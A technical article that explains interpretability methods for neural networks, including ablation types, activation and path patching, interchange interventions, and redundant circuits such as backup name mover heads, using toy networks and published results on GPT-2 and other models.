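The same thing happens when Claude answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The graph leads back to the letter B beside the right answer but leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless". They suggest scoring pairs of features instead, one at each of the two positions, since an attention score depends on both. But the number of pairs grows very quickly. Hanna and colleagues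 note that more recent work has begun to include attention in the graphs.

Graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity sometimes matters to the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer. When a question mentions someone well known, such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress these, and the model answers. This is double prevention, like Billy's shot at the enemy pilot. Because the "can't answer" features are inactive, they contribute nothing to the output and don't appear in the graph.

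An analyst can add inactive features by hand, but has to know which of tens of millions of features to look for. Ameisen and colleagues found inactive features by comparing pairs of prompts, one about a known name such as Michael Jordan and one about an unknown name such as "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features active in at least one prompt of each pair.

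## What question does removing a component answer?

Removing a component tests whether the model's behavior depends on it, in Hall's sense, which a decomposition does not test. The analyst removes the component's information, runs the model again and checks whether the behavior still occurs. Lawyers use the same reasoning in the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act.

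*Explaining by Removing* (2020) compares removal methods to what psychologists call subtractive counterfactuals, in which people imagine how things would have turned out without some event. An analyst has to define "without" by choosing a value to replace the component.

### Four replacements

Each common type of ablation uses a different replacement, and so implies a different contrast:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. The contrast is with a component that outputs nothing.
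- Mean ablation uses the component's average over a reference set of inputs. The contrast is with its typical value.
- Resample ablation uses its value on a randomly chosen input from that set, usually averaged over many draws. The contrast is with some other input of the same kind.
- Optimal ablation uses whichever constant disturbs the model's outputs least across the set. The contrast is with the least harmful value that says nothing about the input.

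*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls all four "total" ablations, because the replacement does not depend on the current input. Activation patching often takes the replacement from a closely matched prompt instead, which can leave some of the original information in place.

In the toy network y = min(a + b, 1) + c, suppose the reference set contains only the clean run (a = 1, b = 1, c = 0.5) and the contrast run (a = 0, b = 0, c = 0.5). The table shows how much each ablation lowers the clean output of 1.5.

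| Removed | Zero | Mean | Resample, on average | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a and b together | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Component c is 0.5 in both runs, so its mean is 0.5 and mean ablation changes nothing. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) gives the general rule that zero ablation of an attention head removes both its average output and the variation around that average, while mean ablation removes only the variation. A component that pushes every output in the reference set toward refusal by the same amount would therefore look unimportant under mean ablation.

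In the last row, a and b are replaced by their means, 0.5 each. These add up to 1, which just reaches the cap, so the clean output doesn't change. But the same replacement raises the contrast run's output from 0.5 to 1.5, so the 0 in the table does not mean that the network could do without a and b. The constants that minimize squared error add up to 0.5 and give y = 1 in both runs, halfway between the two correct outputs.

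### How much the choice matters in real models

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean ablation by removing the 1% of units most closely linked to each of a set of grammatical rules. In five models, including Llama and Mistral, the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The average activation in those models is almost zero, so replacing an activation with the average is nearly the same as replacing it with zero. In GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

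The two types of removal also gave similar results in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026). Replacing the outputs of five selected heads in Llama 3.1 8B with zeros lowered its score on grade-school math problems by 40.6%, and replacing them with means lowered it by 36.3%. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6%.

Mean ablation and zero ablation gave very different results when García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) tested GPT-2 small on completing acronyms, such as "CEO" after "The Chief Executive Officer". In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, they worked backward through the model, ablating one component at a time and deleting it if the predictions barely changed. With mean ablation, they could delete all but two of the 144 heads, as long as they kept the MLPs, and the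 model still got every validation prompt right. With zero ablation, they could shrink the model by only about 20% before accuracy collapsed. So the task required prompt-specific information from very few heads, but it did require the constant amounts that many heads add. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that later components malfunction without those amounts.

### Lost information and false information

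Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information that later layers would have used. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or as unlike anything in its training.

They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. Without the component's information, a sensible output is 50% for each label. If the analyst instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the model is certain of the wrong label. Under KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, the first error is about 0.69 and the second is infinite, even though the inserted value is normal for that component.

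Optimal ablation is meant to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. The replacement is the constant

a* = argminₐ E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

where M(X) is the model's normal output on an input X, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. In practice, Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. No other total ablation can do less damage on average. A random replacement that doesn't depend on the input is just a mixture of constants, and a mixture can't beat the best constant in it.

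The table reports a test of optimal ablation on GPT-2 small, using the task of choosing between two names. For the median component, it gives the damage under optimal ablation as a share of the damage under each older type of ablation. It also shows how closely each type's ranking of components matched the ranking from matched prompts with different names.

| Ablation | Optimal damage as a share | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
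|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

Li and Janson conclude that the older measurements consist mostly of spoofing. Their reasoning is convincing, since the optimal constant carries no information about the input and still does far less harm. But replacing a component with that constant answers a slightly different question, namely how well the model *could* do without the component if given the most helpful constant. Li and Janson acknowledge that the constants may bring in mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task, though they think this unlikely for complex tasks. They also note that some components may have no neutral value, because every value they take conveys something definite.

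Later results were less favorable to optimal ablation. Mueller and colleagues used three kinds of replacement value to find circuits for the name task in GPT-2 small, then measured how far each circuit's behavior was from the full model's. The distance was 0.30 for optimal constants, 0.29 for means and 0.03 for values from contrast prompts, where 0 is best. The comparison favored contrast prompts because the final test used them too. Mueller and colleagues also learned the constants in a simplified way to save computing time, and they report that optimal ablation becomes impractical as models grow. The type of ablation in the final test also affected results in work by Arora and colleagues, where strong gradient-based methods did much worse when the test zeroed the components outside a circuit than when it swapped in values from another input.

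Values that are each ordinary can form an unnatural combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the values of two neurons, plotted as a point, always fall within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Combining the first neuron's value on the first input with the second neuron's value on the second input gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues call such a divergence from natural values harmless if it doesn't affect the later computation, and "pernicious" if it activates pathways that the model doesn't use on natural inputs. Whether a divergence is harmless or pernicious can depend on the claim the analyst wants to make.

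Distance from natural values is a poor warning sign. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models, then replaced activations to switch an answer, for example from "he" to "she". On that task, two common distance measures did worse than chance at detecting which successes depended on a planted pathway. A better test forced later neurons back into the range they show in natural runs with the same answer and measured how much of the effect disappeared, but it often missed pathways that kept each individual neuron within its range.

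In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was about 30% for one method on a verb-agreement task, when Liu and Chen barred that method from using the directions that normally carry the answer. All these interventions were meant to change an answer, so the rates may differ when a component is simply removed.

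### Necessary for this task or for every task

A behavior can depend on a component that does nothing specific to it, much as a forest fire depends on oxygen. Li and Subramani therefore compare each removal with a control. They zero a task's circuit, zero a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs, and define

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

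By this measure, circuits made of whole heads and MLPs were necessary for five of six tasks. But removing another task's circuit did nearly as much harm. With one method for finding circuits, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the other tasks' circuits did. With a second method, the gap was 5.4 points. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks, though few neurons recurred from one example to the next. The conclusions also held under mean ablation.

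A large drop after removal is therefore weak evidence that a component explains a particular behavior. The analyst should also check which other behaviors get worse.

### Total and direct effects

After an ablation, the software normally recomputes everything downstream, so the result is the component's total effect. That includes the responses of later layers, which sometimes compensate for the loss, a behavior researchers call self-repair. To measure the direct effect, the analyst holds the later components at their original values and lets the replacement reach only the final output.

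Both are cases of a more general choice. Li and Janson distinguish replacing a component's value everywhere from replacing it on a single edge of the graph, which gives the new value to only one recipient. Replacing it on every outgoing edge is the same as ablating the component.

In the toy network, zeroing a and b together has a total effect of −1. The direct effect is 0, because a and b reach the output only through the capped unit, which the second experiment holds at 1. For c, both effects are −0.5. The total effect answers the but-for question. The direct effect resembles the Halpern–Pearl test, which holds some variables at their actual values to isolate one route from cause to effect.

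### Removing inputs and weights

Occlusion applies the same test to the input. The analyst covers part of an image with a gray patch, or masks a word, and records how far the model's score falls. Much of that drop may occur simply because the patch looks strange.

Li and Janson describe two remedies. One fills each missing pixel with a value that is likely given the pixels around it. The other trains the model to treat a fixed value as "missing", but this changes the model under study. If the training randomly switches off internal components, it also encourages the model to spread each computation over several of them, which makes the model's behavior harder to locate.

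An analyst can also edit the weights to remove a component for every input and token position at once. García-Carrasco and colleagues point out that because components add their outputs to the residual stream, zero ablation is equivalent to deleting the component, and mean ablation to replacing it with a fixed vector.

Removing individual weights also requires choosing what to replace them with. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damaged parts of Gemma 3 1B by replacing weights with either zeros or averages. Using the overall average was almost the same as zeroing the weights, because that average was close to zero. Using row or column averages changed the generated text in less consistent ways.

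### Averaging over every order

Removing a from the clean run costs nothing, but adding a to the contrast run raises the output by 1. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how to share the gains of cooperation, averages over such situations. Start with every component at its baseline value, switch them to their actual values one at a time, and record how much the output changes when component i switches. Then average over all possible orders:

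φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all n! orders of the n components. S is the set of components that come before i in a given order, and v(S) is the output when only the components in S have their actual values.

With the contrast run as the baseline, a adds 1 in the half of the orders where it comes before b, and 0 in the rest. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.5, as is b's. c's value never changes, so its Shapley value is 0. The scores add up to 1, the full difference between the runs.

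The Shapley value measures how much a component adds on average when we don't know which of the others are already in place. *Explaining by Removing* presents it as a concise summary of many subtractive counterfactuals. But the summary doesn't show what a and b have in common. A component that always added exactly 0.5 would get the same score as a, 0.5, but removing it from the clean run would lower the output, whereas removing a does not. Calculating the value exactly also requires every subset of components. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLPs, which form about 10⁴⁷ subsets, so researchers estimate the average from a sample.

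### How to fill in what is missing

When the baseline is a whole dataset, the analyst must choose how to fill in the absent features. The observational approach draws them from cases that match the present features, while the interventional approach draws them from the whole dataset regardless of the present features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches generally agree only when the features are independent.

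*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates the difference with a model that ignores its second input, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and they are 0 or 1 equally often. When both are 1, learning x₂ under the observational approach also reveals x₁, so adding x₂ first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, while adding it second changes nothing.

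| Input | Observational score | Interventional score |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | 0.25 | 0 |

Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional scores because a program's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the real things those inputs describe affect one another. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) also stresses that the intervention changes the numbers in the computer, not the world.

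One argument for the observational approach is that the interventional one can give the model impossible combinations of inputs, such as x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 1. Some researchers also want to credit features for indirect influence, according to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). For example, if a bank removes a sensitive feature from its model, an observational score may show that the remaining features still carry the same information.

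Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and observational scores depends on the question. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and set each applicant's highest-scoring features to the average. This lowered the predicted risk much more when the features were chosen by interventional scores than by observational ones. In another, they simulated how leukemia cells respond to a drug, with 40 of 1,000 genes causing the response. The observational scores found more of those 40 genes, because the model had often used just one of several correlated genes and these scores spread that gene's credit to the others.

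Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, rejects this compromise and considers the observational approach unsound on causal grounds. The interventional approach does seem right for explaining what a model did, since an input the model never uses can't be the reason for its output. The gene experiment, however, used the model only as a means of studying the cells.

Inside a network, the observational approach can fail to remove anything. In both of the toy network's runs, a equals b, so filling in a from runs where b = 1 restores a = 1. Li and Janson make a similar point about real models, where the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly. An analyst who wants to remove a neuron's information therefore has to accept combinations of values that the model would almost never produce on its own.

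## What question does swapping in an activation from another run answer?

Ablation removes everything a component carries, so a behavior can break for many reasons. Activation patching replaces the component's activation with the one it had on a second, closely matched prompt, so the component loses only the information that distinguished the first prompt from the second.

Heimersheim and Nanda break the procedure into steps, using the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

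1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the output of one component, such as an MLP, with the saved value.
3. Let the later layers compute as usual, and record how far the logits have moved from "Rome" toward "Paris".
4. Repeat for every other component of interest.

Patching answers the contrastive question of whether the difference between these two inputs reaches the output through this component. A component that pushes the model toward city names in general may be essential to both answers, but its value barely changes between the runs, so patching it has almost no effect, just as transplanting c had none in the toy network y = min(a + b, 1) + c.

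### The choice of contrast prompt

The question that patching answers depends on the second prompt. Patching between the Colosseum prompt and its Italian translation finds the components that handle language. Patching between "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in ..." finds the components that select which fact to recall.

Heimersheim and Nanda list several contrasts for the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to":

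| Names in the contrast prompt | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|
| Mary and John, then Mary | Which name is right, but not its position |
| John and Mary, then Mary | Which name is right, and its position |
| John and Mary, then Alice | Whether a name repeats |
| Alice and Bob, then Charlie | The names, and whether one repeats |

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes such prompts and found a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has appeared twice. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer attention away from the repeated name, and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

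The contrast prompt affects which of these heads an analyst finds. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked all 144 heads in GPT-2 small by patching. An induction head that helps detect the repetition ranked second when the contrast prompt had three different names, but it and the other three induction heads dropped out of the top 26 when the contrast prompt swapped the two names. With the swapped names, both prompts contain a repeated name, so these heads' outputs differ little between them.

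### Noising and denoising

Noising patches a contrast value into the clean run to see whether the behavior breaks, which Heimersheim and Nanda interpret as a test of whether the activation is necessary to maintain the behavior. Denoising patches a clean value into the contrast run to see whether the behavior returns, which they interpret as a test of whether the activation is sufficient to restore it. By these tests, in the toy network, a is sufficient but not necessary.

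Whether an activation is "sufficient" or "necessary" depends on the pair of prompts. A "sufficient" activation produces the behavior only in combination with what the contrast run already supplies, such as the grammar of the sentence. An activation is "necessary" if replacing it with its value from the contrast run disrupts the behavior, though a different replacement might do no harm.

A component can also pass the sufficiency test because its activation already includes the results of earlier components. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an attention head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a later neuron that responds to the two words together. The contrast prompt consists of random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Patching only the neuron's clean value into the run on random words restores it, because that value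 already reflects the head's output. Patching in only the head's clean value does not.

Noising therefore tests dependence relative to a specified alternative value. Denoising is closer to a test of production, but it shows what a component can produce in the contrast run, not what it produced in the clean run. In the toy network's clean run, b also fed the cap, and denoising a doesn't show how much of the output to credit to each.

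### The natural indirect effect

Patching is a form of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Here the cause is the change of prompt and the intermediate variable is the component, M. Let x be the clean input and x′ the contrast input, and let Y(x, M(x′)) be the metric when the model runs on x but M has the value it would take on x′. Then:

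noising score = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x′))

denoising score = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′, M(x′))

Pearl's natural indirect effect holds the input at its baseline value and changes only the intermediate variable. In the notation of *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014), it is the denoising score. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead use "natural indirect effect" for the noising score and call Pearl's quantity the "pure indirect effect", so readers need the formula to tell which quantity is meant. "Indirect" refers to the route from the prompt to the output through M. This includes M's effects through later layers, so it corresponds to what researchers running an ablation study would call M's total effect.

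Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the two scores differ by an interaction term:

interaction = Y(x) − Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x′)) + Y(x′)

The noising score is the denoising score plus this interaction. For component a in the toy network, the interaction is 1.5 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 0.5 = −1, so the noising score is 1 + (−1) = 0. The interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. This dependence is always possible in a transformer, because the residual stream carries information around every component and later layers combine that information with the component's output.

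These interactions can be large. One name mover head in GPT-2 small had the highest denoising score, 2.575 logits, but its noising score was only 0.294, which ranked 12th. Its contribution shrinks when the rest of the model also runs on the clean prompt. In contrast, restoring just one of the nine heads that help detect the repeated name has almost no effect, but all nine rank in the top 26 by noising score.

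The size of the interaction depends on how far changing the prompt shifts the component's output, how far it shifts everything that bypasses the component, and how nonlinear the later layers' response is. If the later layers respond linearly, there is no interaction. The table gives the rank correlation between the two scores across all heads in a model.

| Task | Contrast | Model | Correlation |
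|---|---|---|---|
| Singular or plural verb | One word changed | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Names | Names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Names | Three different names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Names | Three different names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |

Researchers often test methods for finding circuits on small transformers compiled from hand-written programs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 such transformers, so they are an easy test.

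They recommend using the interaction as a diagnostic instead of trying to eliminate it. That seems right, and the word "curse" in their title is too strong. The interaction is one score minus the other, so anyone who patches in both directions has already measured it. The warning applies to analysts who run only noising and treat the score as the component's own contribution.

Analysts also tend to reuse a head's score when they describe a larger circuit, but a head that moves the logit difference by 0.5 when patched might have a different effect if an earlier head changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one head at a time generally can't determine this, because it leaves out the runs in which the analyst sets both heads. They added those runs for pairs of S-inhibition and name mover heads in GPT-2 small.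 In the median run, changing the S-inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size, although the largest change within a run had a median of 17.4%. The changes were also small on 24 new prompts.

This doesn't contradict the large interactions above, which involve everything that differs between two prompts, not just one other head. Kadu and colleagues also forced the name mover's output to chosen values. That leaves out the effect of S-inhibition heads on where the name mover attends, which is their main influence on it.

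### Following one path

Patching a component affects every later component that receives its output. Path patching limits the change to one route. Wang and colleagues used it to measure how one head, the sender, affects a later one, the receiver:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender at its contrast value and all other heads held at their clean values. Save the value the receiver would have taken.
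3. Run the clean prompt once more, change only the receiver to this saved value, and record the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through another head. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that path patching can distinguish whether component A affects the output only through B or affects it directly while B amplifies or dampens the signal. Ordinary patching can't distinguish these cases.

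Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of paths. They rewrite the network so that each path has its own copy of the input, then give the contrast input only to the paths they want to change. Consider a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their result to the stream:

y = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

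In y = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x, the input x appears four times, once per path. Suppose f₀ doubles its input, f₁ squares its input, and the clean input is 1, so y = 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. Setting only the first x to 0 gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so changing the path through both layers lowers y by 8. Patching f₀ everywhere with its output at x = 0 gives 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, a drop of 10, because it also changes the path from f₀ straight to the output. Pearl calls the effect along chosen paths a path-specific effect, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe their method as a deterministic version of it.

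They used the method to test the standard account of induction heads in a small two-layer model. In that account, an induction head can find the token to copy because an earlier head has marked each position with the token before it. On their scale, 100% means that the hypothesis reproduces the model's loss on every token, and 0% means that it does no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant. The standard account scored 28.2%, which rose to 48.6% when they also allowed paths through other first-layer heads that attend to the same token. The standard mechanism is real, but about half of what these heads do on ordinary text involves other paths.

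### Testing a proposed algorithm

Patching can show that a difference passes through a component without showing what the component represents. Researchers who work on causal abstraction also ask whether the component plays the role of a particular variable in a proposed algorithm. They swap activations in the same way, which they call an interchange intervention, but they compare the result with the algorithm's prediction.

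*Faithful, Interpretable Model Explanations via Causal Abstraction* (2022), a post from the Stanford AI Lab, uses a network that adds three numbers as an example. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get S, then adds the third. On 1, 3 and 5, S is 4 and the output is 9. On 4, 5 and 6, S is 9 and the output is 15. Under this hypothesis, putting the second run's S into the first run should give 9 + 5 = 14. If copying one hidden neuron's activation from the second run into the first makes the network output 14, that is evidence that the neuron holds S. The test is demanding because neither original run outputs 14.

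Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. If every variable in the algorithm has a matching part of the network and all the predictions hold, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. A network can add perfectly and still fail this test if it computes the sums another way.

A network may spread a variable over many neurons. Distributed alignment search therefore looks for a direction in the space of activations and swaps only the part of the activation that lies along it:

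patched activation = h + [(h′ − h) · v] v

Here h is the original activation, h′ is the activation from the other run, and v is a unit vector in the direction being swapped. Gradient descent adjusts v until the swaps produce the predicted outputs.

### Directions the model does not normally use

A search that rewards the right output may find a direction that produces it by an unusual route. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that turns its input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and then computes

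y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

so that y always equals x. The signal travels through h₃. The value h₁ varies with the input but has no effect, and h₂ could affect the output but is always 0. Now run the network on 1 and patch from a run on 5, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and y becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly without touching h₃.

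They found a similar case in GPT-2 small by searching for a direction that represents which of the two names came first. In the table, a reduction of 100% would mean that the model gives both names the same probability, and a larger reduction means that it gives the wrong name a higher probability.

| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| A whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
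| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that the next weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part that the next weights ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP layer had a large effect, although patching the whole layer had almost none. Most of that effect disappeared when the part of the direction that the next weights ignore was removed. Removing that part shouldn't matter if the direction carries the signal by itself. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check, so patching a direction can also find something the model uses.

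Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such results illusions and regard them as facts about how networks distribute information. They add that a direction that changes 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% of them right, looks like the result of a failed search. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so a component that consistently removes half the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

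Wu and colleagues add that the check would reject even h₃ in the small network, because dropping the ignored part cuts its effect to 20%. The effect drops this far because the remaining part is shorter than before. If we rescale that part to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, both h₃ and the misleading direction keep their full effect. Either way, the check can't identify the right direction in this network, although it did separate the two cases in GPT-2.

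The two groups partly answer different questions. The misleading direction controls the output, which is enough for someone who wants to steer the model. But no natural input moves h₂ away from 0, so the patch can't explain how the network produced its original answer.

### States that no input produces

As with ablation, swapping in an activation can create unnatural states even without a search for directions. Denoising a in the toy network creates a run with a = 1 and b = 0, although a and b are equal on both inputs. Grant and colleagues extend their circle example by proving that swapping single coordinates between natural activations will eventually produce an unnatural one, unless the natural activations fill a box aligned with the axes. They also measured divergence from natural activations in three common methods, including distributed alignment search.

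They built a small example to show how this can mislead. The network has three hidden units and sorts inputs into classes A and B. Natural A inputs activate the first or second unit. Adding the average difference between the classes to one B input makes the network label it A, but only by activating the third unit, which no natural input activates. An analyst who looked only at the label would think the patch had used the network's normal mechanism. In an extended version, the patched state still produces the label A in some contexts but a third class in others.

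Analysts can reduce such divergences. Grant and colleagues penalize the search when a patched state is far from the average of natural states that should represent the same thing. On a synthetic task, searching with this penalty instead of the usual objective cut a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. A small penalty also reduced divergence in a 7-billion-parameter language model without lowering accuracy. They acknowledge that keeping patched states closer to natural ones makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

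### Many explanations can pass

Even a perfect score on interchange interventions may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit, and 85 circuits reproduced its behavior perfectly on their own. On average, each could be interpreted as a combination of simpler logic gates in 535.8 ways. The researchers also tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions. Both matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto its neurons.

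As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to about four gates.

Some of these explanations are compatible. In the toy network, for example, a is enough to reach the cap, and so is b. Two algorithms that assign different roles to the same neurons are a more serious problem, at least for someone who wants to know which one the network computes.

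One reply that Méloux and colleagues discuss is to accept any explanation that predicts and controls the model well enough for the purpose. Another is to set stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to justify each component it leaves out. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't settle the matter in their experiments. Large language models may behave differently from tiny networks, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should explain why. They still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that recognizes handwritten digits.

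Patching one component at a time adds to the ambiguity. Kadu and colleagues consider an idealized family of models in which components affect one another linearly and the output is a polynomial of degree at most three in their values. Single patches leave 30% of the family's dimensions undetermined when there are two components and 71.4% when there are five. Patching components jointly at enough different values removes the ambiguity.

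Another source is the freedom to choose how an algorithm maps onto the network. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) argue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that an experiment can refute a causal model only if people have already agreed which actions count as which interventions. Otherwise, a defender of the model can reply that the experimenter performed the wrong intervention. For example, whether overwriting a neuron sets S to 9 depends on the proposed mapping. Grant and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that, under some assumptions, a flexible enough nonlinear mapping can align any algorithm with a network. For an interchange test to be informative, the analyst therefore has to restrict the mappings in advance, for example to single directions, and check the chosen mapping on inputs that weren't used to find it.

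## What happens when causes back each other up or cancel out?

Changing one component at a time works well when each component adds to the output independently of the others. It can give badly wrong results when one component can replace another, or when a later component undoes what an earlier one did.

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain part of the difficulty. Suppose components A and B both feed C, and only C reaches the output. If C is an AND gate, it needs both inputs. If C is an OR gate, either input is enough.

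When a behavior needs both inputs A and B (an AND gate), noising one input at a time identifies both, since corrupting either one breaks the behavior. Denoising identifies neither, because restoring one input leaves the other at its contrast value. The results are reversed when either input is enough (an OR gate). Noising one input has no effect while the other is intact, but restoring either one in the contrast run brings the behavior back.

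The capped part of the toy network, min(a + b, 1), is an OR gate. Changing it to max(a + b − 1, 0) would make it an AND gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds the ADDER gate, a plain sum. The table gives the scores for a when a and b are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the contrast run.

| Gate | Loss from noising a | Gain from denoising a | Interaction |
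|---|---|---|---|
| AND: max(a + b − 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR: min(a + b, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER: a + b | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The interaction is the noising score minus the denoising score. It is positive when the inputs depend on each other for their effect, negative when they can replace each other, and zero when their effects add.

### Circuits with half an OR gate

Most programs that search for circuits use only noising. Chen and colleagues work out what three of them do with an OR gate:

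- ACDC tries deleting each connection in turn and leaves it out for good if the output barely changes. It deletes one input, then finds that it can't delete the other. The order of the search determines which input survives.
- EdgePruning learns which connections to keep. It also keeps one input, and its starting values determine which.
- Edge attribution patching estimates each connection's effect while all the others are intact, so it finds neither input.

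Analysts miss redundant causes partly because they look for a small, faithful circuit. The smallest circuit that reproduces the model's output contains every input of each AND and ADDER gate but only one input of each OR gate. *Interpretability in the Wild* introduced a second standard, completeness, for this reason. A complete circuit still behaves like the full model after the analyst removes the same components from both. Chen and colleagues use a simpler test, measuring how badly the model performs without the whole circuit.

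Their own method runs every search with both noising and denoising and combines the effects. It labels a connection AND if only the noising circuit contains it, OR if only the denoising circuit does, and ADDER if both do. They tested it on GPT-2 small with the name task, a task about years ("The war lasted from 1517 to 15") and a task about agreement ("Many girls insulted" should continue with "themselves").

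The labels passed a reasonable check. Removing two connections from the same AND gate did about as much damage as removing one. With OR gates, removing one connection had little effect. With ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

The combined circuits were also more complete. Removing them hurt the model noticeably more than removing circuits found by noising alone, across six circuit sizes from 100 to 5,000 connections. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. For 1,000-connection circuits on the name task, two EdgePruning runs that used only noising differed by about 90 more connections, on average, than two combined runs. For ACDC, the same gap was about 22 connections.

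The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, meaning that they reproduced the model's output about as well. The exception was edge attribution patching, where the combined circuits were clearly more faithful. Chen and colleagues admit that the similar results make it hard to show that their circuits are better.

The proportions of the three gates are harder to interpret. ACDC found roughly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, while the other two programs found far fewer OR connections. The proportions may therefore depend on the search method as much as on GPT-2. The labels also depend on the two circuits being the same size, because a larger noising circuit makes some ADDER connections look like AND connections.

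In the name circuit, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while AND gates joined heads with different functions.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) first found this kind of redundancy by accident, while studying the name task in GPT-2 small. Removing all three name mover heads, to check that none had been missed, lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Other heads had begun to supply the name, and the paper calls the eight strongest of them backup name movers. Four of the eight behaved much like ordinary name movers even before the removal. The others behaved differently, for example by copying both names equally.

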